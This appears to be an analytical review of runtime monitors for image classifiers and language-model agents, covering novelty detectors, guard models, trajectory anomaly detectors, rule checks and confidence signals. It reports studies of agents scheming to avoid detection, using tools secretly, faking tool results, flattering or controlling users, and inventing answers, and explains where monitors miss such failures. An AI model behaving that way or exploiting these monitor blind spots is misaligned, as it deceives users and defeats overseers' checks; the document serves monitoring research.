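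Li and colleagues call the whole approach "fundamentally flawed", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They establish that some novel inputs will get past any score computed from a classifier's features, but they also accept that detectors can do reasonably well on benchmarks and that extensive pre-training generally helps.

Their argument also helps explain the success of MSP. Doubt between two labels is good evidence that the chosen label may be wrong but only weak evidence that the input is novel. Yang and colleagues found that the largest logit was 0.7 percentage points better than MSP at detecting new classes but 2.8 points worse at detecting errors. It ranked new classes almost exactly as MSP did. Its advantage came from giving misclassified familiar photographs higher familiarity scores, which is the opposite of what a safety monitor should do.

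### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared novelty detection and error detection on the task of finding the runway in images taken during landing, where errors are dangerous. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or placed its box too inaccurately, which happened on 20.2% of the images.

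The first of three monitors checked the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions engineers designed the system for, and rejected images taken when the aircraft's position or angle was outside the range for a normal approach. The novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training images. The OMS monitor checked whether the network's output values resembled those it had produced for correct detections. The figures in every column except the last are shares of all test images, and the last column is calculated from the others.

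| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since they catch mostly different errors. The last column is less encouraging, because the model would also be wrong on 20% of images rejected at random. The novelty monitor was therefore barely better than chance on these images, while the OMS monitor was almost twice as good. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, compared with a little over 42% for three random monitors with the same rejection rates.

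The three monitors together also rejected 39% of the network's correct outputs. The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and they conclude that the system would reject too many correct outputs to be suitable for safety-critical use.

### Thresholds for threats nobody has seen

A developer has to set a monitor's threshold before an unforeseen threat arrives. Dang and colleagues measured how much this constraint matters for catching errors by tuning each threshold on familiar images alone, familiar images plus the threat to come, familiar images plus eight other threats, or all of these together.

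Thresholds worked best when the only threat in the tuning data was the one the monitor would later face. Adding the eight other threats made the thresholds worse. With those eight in the data, including the later threat made no significant difference, because the other examples diluted it. The mixed data contained heavily altered images that the classifier still got right and barely altered ones that it got wrong, so the scores of correct and incorrect outputs overlapped more.

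For a developer who knows nothing about the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend using familiar images alone and maximising the g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of correct outputs passed).

A monitor that catches 80% of errors and passes 90% of correct outputs scores 0.85. Even this method requires labelled errors on familiar images.

### Whether novelty still adds information

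These results can support the case for novelty alarms. Developers need labelled errors to tune and test an error detector, and they have none from situations nobody foresaw. A novelty detector needs only familiar data, so it might raise an alarm in those situations, where an error detector has no basis for one.

The objection is partly mistaken about how error detectors work, since Guérin and colleagues built all six of their monitors without examples of errors. Labels are needed to choose a good threshold and to measure how well the monitor works. A more important question is whether an error detector built on familiar data keeps working on unfamiliar data. Dario and colleagues tested this by adding noise, fog, blur and brightness to the landing images. The table converts their results into the share of errors each monitor caught and the share of correct outputs it rejected. A monitor does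 better than chance only if the first share is larger than the second.

| Images | Outputs wrong | Novelty monitor: errors caught | Novelty monitor: correct outputs rejected | OMS monitor: errors caught | OMS monitor: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
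| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |

Under heavy noise, the novelty monitor was more useful than the OMS monitor. The OMS monitor did far worse than chance, while the novelty monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. The novelty monitor therefore identified a dangerous condition, but it did not distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

Detecting an unfamiliar condition is more useful the more that condition raises the failure rate. Heavy noise raised it from 20% to 82%, which is a good reason to stop using the network. Heavy fog raised it only to 29%, so a novelty monitor that shuts the system down in heavy fog discards about seven correct outputs for every three wrong ones. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the failure rate, but the novelty monitor rejected no more images than usual, presumably because the blur hardly changed the four properties it measured.

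Dario and colleagues suggest rejecting clearly abnormal images first and using the OMS monitor on the rest. They accept losing the outputs for the rejected images because such corruption is rare. The results support that order for severe faults such as a noisy camera, but give little reason to expect a novelty alarm to help with subtler changes.

### Why adaptation widens the gap

The relation between novelty and error also depends on how well the agent adapts. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are novel, and a detector flags exactly those 100. The agent fails 45 of the 900 familiar tasks. The table shows what happens when developers improve only the agent's handling of novel tasks.

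| Agent | Failures on novel tasks | Failures on familiar tasks | Alarms that are real | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts poorly | 60 | 45 | 60% | 57% |
| Adapts well | 10 | 45 | 10% | 18% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows, but its alarms are less useful with the better agent. The transparency layer that Flehmig and colleagues propose could help the operator dismiss the 90 false alarms, but it would not activate for the 45 failures on familiar tasks.

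Failures on familiar inputs can be common. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) tested an open language model, GPT-OSS 20B, on tool-use tasks from the same dataset the researchers had used to train their monitor. The model failed to call a tool in 34% of the steps that required one. Those steps were familiar relative to that dataset, so a novelty detector with the same reference set would have been unlikely to flag them. The researchers' monitor, which reads the model's internal activity, flagged about three quarters of the omissions.

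An agent's scope can also shrink while its customers' requests stay the same. If an update makes the shop's order tool list prices without tax, the agent may miscalculate refunds it used to get right.

A developer could bring the reference set closer to the agent's scope by adding novel cases that the agent handled correctly and removing familiar ones that it got wrong. Guérin and colleagues tested the removal step on a simplified Outside-the-Box monitor. Leaving out training images that the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. But someone has to check which outputs were right, and the main attraction of a novelty detector was avoiding that work.

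## Detecting abnormal inputs and action sequences in language-model agents

"Out-of-distribution" is harder to define for a language-model agent than for an image classifier. The developer of a classifier can usually identify and search its training set, so it is fairly clear which inputs are unfamiliar. A large language model has trained on much of the public web, and a company that builds an agent on it rarely knows exactly what the training data included. Almost any customer message resembles something in that data, so hardly any count as out-of-distribution, yet the agent still fails on requests that are unusual for its job.

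### Choosing a reference set

Developers therefore usually rely on a smaller reference set from normal use, such as the shop's customer conversations from last year. For an agent, the set can also consist of tasks or whole trajectories. If the agent issues a refund before the customer has agreed, the conversation may still have begun with an ordinary message, and the refund stands out only when the whole trajectory is compared with those in a reference set.

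A reference set may be useless outside the deployment that produced it, so a team that switches to a new model may have to collect a new one. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, then applied it to an agent based on Llama 3.1-8B with the same kind of task and the same tools. The AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama agent's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.89.

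The vagueness of "unfamiliar" also makes monitors hard to test. Many companies use guard models, separate models that classify a conversation as safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models have already been trained on huge collections of known misbehaviour. To test them on something new, researchers would have to discover several new kinds of failure, and the next generation of guard models would probably be trained on those too. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) by training their own monitors on data that excluded some failures.

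### Guard models and unseen misbehaviour

The training data in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), consist of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, plus about 530,000 general examples of following instructions. A monitor may use only these data and a pre-trained model. Each of the seven test sets contains a kind of misbehaviour that the training data exclude. Four sets have unusual prompts, and the other three have ordinary prompts with unusual responses. The models' pre-training data may well include web text about such misbehaviour. They argue that this matters little, because a guard model learns what counts as unsafe mostly from its later training.

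They tested guard models alone and in combination with two OOD detectors. The first is the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's internal features at the last token of the conversation. The second is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts a new one. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that this model gives to the *i*-th of *n* tokens, the usual formula is

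perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*).

The combined score is *S*(guard) + λ*S*(OOD). The researchers made the weight λ as large as they could without reducing detection of familiar misbehaviour. They set each threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. The table gives the share of misbehaviour detected at these thresholds by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters.

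| Misbehaviour | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46% | 65% | 70% |
| Pretending that a failed or non-existent tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Using tools secretly | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37% | 48% | 51% |
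| Extreme flattery | 50% | 54% | 60% |
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31% | 38% | 39% |

On the seven unseen kinds of misbehaviour alone, adding both detectors raises the guard model's average from 31.3% to 39.2%. The paper's headline averages are higher, at 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, because they include the familiar misbehaviour in the first row.

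Adding both detectors can improve a guard model as much as making it larger. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors caught 29.9% of unseen misbehaviour, slightly more than the 28.5% that a 32-billion-parameter guard model caught alone. But adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model gained less than half a point, which Feng and colleagues suspect is due to poor training settings. An ensemble of five guard models did no better than one, because all five tended to make the same mistakes.

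The two rows about tools are the most worrying for an agent's operator. Perplexity averages over the whole conversation, so a few odd tokens hardly affect it. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, yet few of the individual tokens are surprising. The Mahalanobis distance added little for conversations with flattery or attempts at control, because they lay close to familiar ones in the guard model's features. Feng and colleagues think a model's features merge distinctions its training did not require. Li and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier that could not tell dogs from cats.

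The detectors also flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless. The guard model alone flagged none of 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, but combined with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98% of them. The same combination caught only 8.5% of secret tool use. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left average detection unchanged. A shop could likewise add conversations with its first Portuguese customers, once an employee had checked that the agent was handling them correctly.

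An alternative is to train the guard model on more kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues trained one on six of the seven test sets and tested it on the remaining one. They compared it with six separate guard models, each trained on one of those six sets, and counted a case as caught if any of the six models caught it. The broadly trained model caught 82% of scheming, compared with 58% for the six models combined. But it caught fewer jailbreaks (61% compared with 69%) and only 2% of insecure code. Diverse training data helped with some unseen failures, but it was not possible to predict which ones from the results on familiar failures.

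### How an average hides the abnormal step

MOOD scores conversations, most of which contain no long sequence of actions. A simple way to score such a sequence, or trajectory, is to turn each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the embeddings. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested three standard anomaly detectors on such averages, and the best had an F1 of 0.69, where 1 is perfect.

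Averaging works badly partly because it makes a single abnormal step harder to detect as trajectories get longer. If one of a trajectory's *n* steps lies a distance *d* from where a normal step would be, the average moves by *d*/*n*. Averages of normal trajectories vary by about σ/√*n* if individual steps vary independently with standard deviation σ, so the shift relative to this normal variation is *d*/(σ√*n*). A step that is four standard deviations out moves the average of a four-step trajectory by two standard deviations, but that of a 16-step trajectory by only one. Averages also ignore order, so an agent that sends the refund before asking for the customer's consent produces the same average as one that asks first.

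Trajectory Guard instead reads the steps in order with a recurrent network, which updates a running summary after each step. The final summary is a vector of 128 numbers. Training minimises

*L* = max(0, *d*(task, own trajectory) − *d*(task, other trajectory) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error.

The first term pulls a trajectory's vector towards its own task and away from other tasks, so a plan that doesn't suit the request should score as abnormal. The second term trains a decoder to reconstruct the steps from the vector. A network trained only on normal sequences should reconstruct a disordered one badly.

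Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal trajectories, then had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into others, such as "Search for new applications to download" in a telecoms task. The monitor's F1 was 0.92, and the published precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 5% of normal trajectories. Gemini Flash 1.5, prompted to act as a judge, did slightly better at 0.95 but took about 600 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with the monitor's 32. The monitor did worse on longer trajectories because it summarizes every trajectory in 128 numbers, regardless of length. Its F1 was 0.96 for trajectories of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with eleven or more.

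Advani also tested the monitor on failures from other researchers' systems. It flagged 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. This is a serious gap because trajectories from an unfamiliar system may look abnormal whether or not anything went wrong.

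### Locating the error

An operator who receives a flag on a 40-step trajectory still has to find the mistake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a monitor that both flags a faulty trajectory and identifies its first wrong step. The agent could then return to the step before the mistake instead of starting again, although this wouldn't reverse a payment it had already made.

Training such a monitor requires many trajectories with a known error location. Liu and colleagues started with successful trajectories from 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and web navigation. They changed one step in each and had a language model continue from there as if the error were real. Some changes made the task fail, others added pointless loops, and others made the agent carry on after it should have stopped. Because the researchers chose which step to change, they knew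 where the error was without anyone having to label it. They produced 63,484 trajectories, half of them normal. People who reviewed 500 samples agreed with about 95% of the recorded error locations.

The monitor itself is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B.

| Model | Detection (F1) | Error located exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without special training | 70% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B without special training | 68% | 6% |
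| TrajAD | 82% | 54% |
| TrajAD, on a domain left out of its training | 83% | 38% |

An answer counted as exact only if it gave the right step and described the error in roughly the right terms. The second condition was added because models often guessed the step number without recognising what was wrong. The last row covers tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment. The monitor detected errors there about as well as a version trained on those tasks, but the trained version located more of them (53%). This suggests that the ability to detect errors transfers to new tasks better than the ability to locate them.

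All the untrained models in the comparison were small, so the study doesn't show how well a leading model would do. TrajAD learned from errors that the researchers invented, which makes it closer to a guard model than to a novelty detector. Like a guard model, it may be worse at detecting kinds of errors that were not in its training data.

### Predicting failure in systems of several agents

Errors can be harder to trace when several agents share a task. In one example from *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes correct code to find a median, and a second agent, assigned to test it, replaces it with code that finds the maximum. Dream2Discern reads the record after each step and predicts whether the whole task will fail. Here it gave a warning at the step where the tester made the change, two steps before the test failed.

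The monitor learns from past runs with known outcomes, which are expensive to collect. Editing old runs is cheaper, but the outcome may no longer apply. When Zhang and colleagues changed one action or tool result in failed runs and let the agents continue, 86% of the verified continuations succeeded. They therefore left the runs alone and changed the monitor. For each batch of examples, they looked for a small change *V* to the monitor's internal weights that made its predictions worse, then trained its parameters Θ to predict correctly despite that change:

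minimise over Θ the largest *L*(Θ, *V*), with *V* kept small.

The monitor does not use the disturbances at runtime. It classified about 91% of runs correctly on AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs by multi-agent systems, and 88–90% on StepShield, where the test cases involved types of incident absent from training. Most of this accuracy comes from the labelled outcomes. Training without the disturbances lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.6 percentage points in three comparisons and raised it by 0.6 points in a fourth.

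The results look worse for an operator who needs to catch nearly all failures. To catch 95% of them, the monitor had to flag between 32% and 53% of the successful runs, depending on the benchmark and model size. The monitor may also leave operators little time to act. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* found that 61% of the AFTraj-2K failures it examined ended within three steps of the first error.

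That paper also tested its own monitor, which learns only from healthy runs, on the same collection. Its AUROC was about 0.75, and at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 5% of failures. Dream2Discern's AUROC was about 0.96. The two tests did not use identical sets of runs, but the difference suggests that labelled failures substantially improve detection when a company has them.

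### Fixed checks against a learned monitor

A company can also specify what a correct run must contain and check each run directly against that specification. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* compared this approach with its statistical monitor on the same runs. The monitor predicts features of the agent's next step, such as the meaning of its text and the type of action, and accumulates the prediction errors in a CUSUM. The 71% detection rate mentioned earlier came from simulated data, and the paper bases no claims about deployment on it. With real agents, the monitor usually detected loops but caught at most 20% of cases in which a tool had returned the wrong document.

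The fixed checks need no training or threshold. One uses the tool results the agent received to recalculate the total in its answer. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required.

| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculating the total and checking for required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

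For the refund agent, the first check would catch the subtraction error that a novelty detector misses.

The samples are small, so zero alarms in 63 healthy runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 5%. The author had also written the checks after inspecting failures in these same runs. A later test was fairer because it applied the unchanged checks to 120 runs with new tasks. In that test, the first check caught 54% of failures, the two together caught 93%, and neither flagged any of the 64 healthy runs. The agents used small models with seven or eight billion parameters, which make many arithmetic mistakes. A stronger model would make fewer, and its remaining failures might be kinds these checks do not cover.

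Both methods missed some failures. If a tool reports a price of 45 dollars instead of 54, the agent's total agrees with the tool result and its behaviour looks normal. Finding the error requires a second source for the price. Every monitor that scored steps individually also missed slow drift from the original goal.

Fixed checks also help by identifying the fault. The researcher returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check it had failed, but not the correct value. Of these runs, 45% then succeeded, compared with 16% when the agent simply retried from the same step.

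### A rule-based monitor that mostly withheld answers

Rules can also perform badly. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found this with a monitor for agents that answer questions by calling tools. The monitor withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong answers fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, apparently a large improvement.

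But the monitor had withheld a third of all answers, and a withheld answer can't be wrong. Withholding a random share *a* of answers reduces the share of wrong answers from *w* to (1 − *a*)*w*. Here that gives 0.665 × 55.8%, or 37.1%, so random withholding would have achieved about 19 of the 23 percentage points of reduction.

The remaining four points depended on a faulty scoring rule. The benchmark's reference answers described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") instead of giving the correct answer, and the rule accepted answers that repeated some of the same words. Gurram replaced the rule with a program that checks which tools the agent called, with which arguments, and whether the values in its answer match what the correct calls return. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on one set of tasks fell from 63.4% to 5.6% after the change, mostly because the model had invented results without running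 any tool.

With the new marking, the monitor did worse than chance. It withheld answers on 186 of 475 tasks. The agent had got 100 of those 186 wrong without the monitor, while a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. The number of correct answers fell from 144 to 41. Some of this is noise, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagree on about 15% of tasks, and some came from a crude rule that treated list numbering or part of a date as an invented figure. Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination in every model that called tools.

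The monitor also missed a more dangerous mistake. In another experiment, Gurram secretly changed one argument in the agent's first tool call to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. When the changed call ran without errors, the agent failed 67% of the tasks it had solved without the change. The rule about tool errors triggered no more often than usual, because a request for the weather in Manchester is valid. Gurram suggests comparing each argument with what the user asked for.

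Both studies used simple rules, but the successful rules tested whether the answer followed from the evidence. Gurram's monitor checked for signs of trouble, such as tool errors, but an agent can recover from two tool errors or give a wrong answer without any.

### Rules about the order of events

Runtime verification, a branch of formal methods, extends such rules from single values to whole sequences. An engineer writes a requirement in temporal logic, and software turns it into a monitor that follows the events as they happen. For the refund agent, one requirement could be

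□(refund → ◆yes),

which means that at every step, if the agent issues a refund, the customer has said yes at some earlier point. The monitor needs only two states, "not confirmed" and "confirmed". A yes moves it to the second state, and a change in the amount should move it back to the first. If the agent calls the refund tool while the state is "not confirmed", the monitor blocks the call. There is no score to average, so the length of the trajectory makes no difference.

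Rules with a deadline can also detect when an agent fails to act. For example, a rule can require the hydrogen agent to start ventilation within ten seconds of a specified pressure drop.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, proposes combining runtime verification with language models. A model could translate a company's written rules into formal ones, or predict what an agent will probably do next so that the monitor can warn before a violation. Because models make mistakes in both roles, experts or software would check the translated rules, and the monitor would ignore unreliable predictions and fall back on ordinary checking. This is a vision paper without experiments, so it offers no evidence of how well the combination works.

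The guarantee also covers only what the monitor receives as events. A database call is unambiguous, but a reply such as "fine, though I'd rather have it on my gift card" may or may not be a yes. If a language model decides whether it is, the formal rule is only as reliable as that decision.

Rules also catch only the kinds of errors that someone anticipated. In the earlier example of the customer who destroyed a recalled bottle and wants her money back, the agent may check her identity, confirm that the order arrived, calculate the right sum and wait for her yes. It would then pass every rule described so far, even if it registered a return for a bottle that no longer exists. An OOD detector might raise an alarm on her message because no customer in the reference set had mentioned a recall. The main reason to run a detector alongside the rules is that it might catch such cases, even though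 many of its other alarms will concern messages as harmless as the Swahili conversations.

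## Whether an agent's own confidence predicts its failures

A monitor that uses the agent's own confidence needs neither rules written in advance nor a reference set, so it could work even on a request nobody foresaw, like the one about the recalled bottle. This works only if the agent is less confident on tasks it will fail and the difference appears early enough for someone to act on it.

### Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement

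The simplest way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask for it. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents rate their confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call. The model writes the number like any other text, so this also works through an API that returns only text.

A monitor can also look for doubt in the probabilities a language model computes for each possible next token. One measure is the perplexity of what the agent wrote. Another is entropy, which shows how widely the model spread its probability over all the candidates:

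*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

If the refund agent is split evenly between two order numbers, *H* is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, *H* is 0.06. An even split between the words "refund" and "reimbursement" also gives 0.69 but is harmless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for actions, because an agent may be choosing among several equally good ones.

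The third signal is agreement between repeated runs. If five of eight runs give a refund of 54.04 dollars and three give 41.64, the entropy of the answers is 0.66. If all eight give the same amount, the entropy is zero, even if that amount is wrong. Eight runs use eight times as much compute as one, and their answers can be compared only after they finish, so this signal cannot give an early warning. The shop would also have to make the extra runs on a copy of its database to avoid paying the refund eight times.

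### Combining the steps of a trajectory

Stated confidence and token probabilities each give a value at every step, and a monitor has to combine these values into one score. Suppose an agent's stated confidence over four steps is 90, 90, 40 and 90. The mean is 77.5, the minimum is 40 and the last value is 90. The minimum captures the doubtful third step, while the last value reflects it only if the agent took that step into account.

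Multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds seems more principled, but like the formula *p*ⁿ it assumes independent steps. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is exactly right for each step, and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation ρ, the true probability is

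*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Errors tend to cluster in real runs, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps usually underestimates the chance that a run is free of errors. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors, but 62% were.

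Multiplying an agent's stated confidence across steps can overestimate its chance of success, because overconfidence compounds. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of four independent steps but has only an 80% chance of getting each one right, multiplying gives an 81% chance of success, about twice the real 41%.

### Good calibration without a useful warning

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that tasks with a stated confidence of 70% succeed 70% of the time. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always states 60% is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives failures and successes the same score. If the same agent stated 99% before every success and 95% before every failure, it would be badly overconfident, but its AUROC would be 1, and flagging tasks with a stated confidence below 97% would catch every failure.

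Recalibrating an agent's confidence doesn't add information about which runs will fail. On ALFWorld, an agent running on Llama 3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.29, so it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Lin and colleagues recalibrated its forecasts with a function that could not reverse their order. The average gap between forecast and success rate fell from 65 percentage points to almost zero, but the AUROC rose only to 0.50, because the corrected forecast was about 11% for nearly every step. The improved average calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found in recent models therefore doesn't guarantee useful alarms.

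### Confidence halfway through and at the end

*Last Step Matters* measured when confidence begins to separate failures from successes. Li and colleagues tested five models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters, all open-weight because closed models do not provide the token probabilities they needed. The agents could search the web and read pages, with at most 80 tool calls per run. They answered 200 questions from BrowseComp (which asks for facts that are hard to find online), 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of expert-level problems). Each model attempted every question eight times.

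To compare runs of different lengths, the researchers truncated runs of at least 11 steps at each tenth of their length. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | Completed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
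| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Averaged over all 15 model-benchmark combinations, stated confidence reached 0.85 at completion. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and none reached 0.70 even at 90% of the run. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway value only to 0.62, and classifiers combining five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

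Token probabilities were less reliable at completion too. The perplexity of the last step had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.85, depending on the model and benchmark. For the two models on which the researchers tested agreement, perplexity outperformed stated confidence only on Humanity's Last Exam.

The difference is clearer at a fixed threshold. These figures are averages over the 15 combinations, in which 62% of runs failed.

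| Time of check | Alarm if confidence is below | Failures caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 62% | 68% |
| Halfway | 90% | 96% | 64% |
| End | 80% | 46% | 95% |
| End | 90% | 76% | 88% |

The halfway alarm at 90% catches nearly every failure only because it flags almost every run. Alarms raised at random would have correctly predicted failure 62% of the time.

### Path switching

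Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one BrowseComp question, the agent had to identify a person who was a headmaster between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. It switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize (60%), then combined the prize with the ambassadorship (55%). This led it to the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels (85%), and two further checks raised its confidence to 90% and then 95%. The answer was correct. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever confidence fell below 60% would have done so only once, at the search that led to Bartels.

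Such switches are common. The researchers searched the trajectories for phrases that signal a change of approach and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Their method missed about a quarter of the switches that people had marked in a sample, so the real numbers are probably higher. The correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the correlation also rose within groups of easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone does not explain the improvement.

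This evidence fits the explanation but does not prove it. Steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has gathered more information, and confidence might improve for that reason alone. Early confidence was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, even though only 37% of runs there contained a detected switch.

The wording of the prompt may also matter. In the main experiment, agents rated whether the next step would return useful information. Two alternative prompts asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the correct answer. The one model tested with them showed the same late rise, but an agent may rightly give a low probability for a path it is about to leave. None of the three prompts asked whether the agent would eventually succeed.

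### Asking the agent about the final outcome

Lin and colleagues asked the agent at every step for the probability that it would eventually succeed. They compared its answers with a baseline based only on the number of steps taken. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. The AUROC values combine predictions from all steps.

| Task and model | Agent's forecast | Step count alone |
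|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Step count predicts failure on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, while failing ones often continue to the 50-step limit. The small difference on HotpotQA could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked its HotpotQA runs better than the step count did, but those runs averaged fewer than three steps, so the step count provided little information for ranking them.

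In all four set-ups, forecasts were more overconfident late in a run than early. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, the average forecast was 12 percentage points below the success rate in the first ten steps and 42 points above it in the last ten. Runs still unfinished after 40 steps usually fail, and the forecasts evidently did not reflect this.

This is compatible with the finding that confidence is most informative at the end, because the two studies measured different things. The AUROC of 0.85 comes from the final step alone, when the agent has settled on an answer, while Lin and colleagues scored every step together. An overconfident agent can also still give higher confidence to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. The agents in *Last Step Matters* were overconfident throughout. Halfway through, their mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. The studies largely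 agree that confidence in the middle of a run predicts the outcome poorly.

Coding is a partial exception. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that agents' confidence halfway through a task had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Agents switched paths about a quarter as often as on BrowseComp. The researchers suggest that creating or changing files commits an agent to a direction, so its early confidence is more likely to be about the solution it ends up with.

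### Signals from repetition and stagnation

Instead of asking the agent, a monitor can check whether it is getting anywhere. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, propose a method called RUPA that passes uncertainty from earlier steps to later ones. Earlier methods such as SAUP and UProp also do this, but they treat a run as a simple sequence. RUPA links each step to the earlier ones it depends on, repeats or responds to. With the default settings, its risk score at step *t* is

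*R*ₜ = *U*ₜ + 0.7*G*ₜ + 0.3*m*ₜ.

*U*ₜ is the entropy of the agent's current output. *G*ₜ is mainly a weighted average of the risk at linked steps, and *m*ₜ is an average over all earlier steps, with more weight on recent ones. Tool errors and empty results also count as uncertainty. Links between repeated actions have the highest preset strength, and a link loses a fifth of its weight with each step of distance.

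Suppose the refund agent searches a third time for an order that two searches have failed to find. It may write the query confidently, so *U*ₜ is only 0.1. If *G*ₜ is 0.8 and *m*ₜ is 0.6, the risk score is 0.84.

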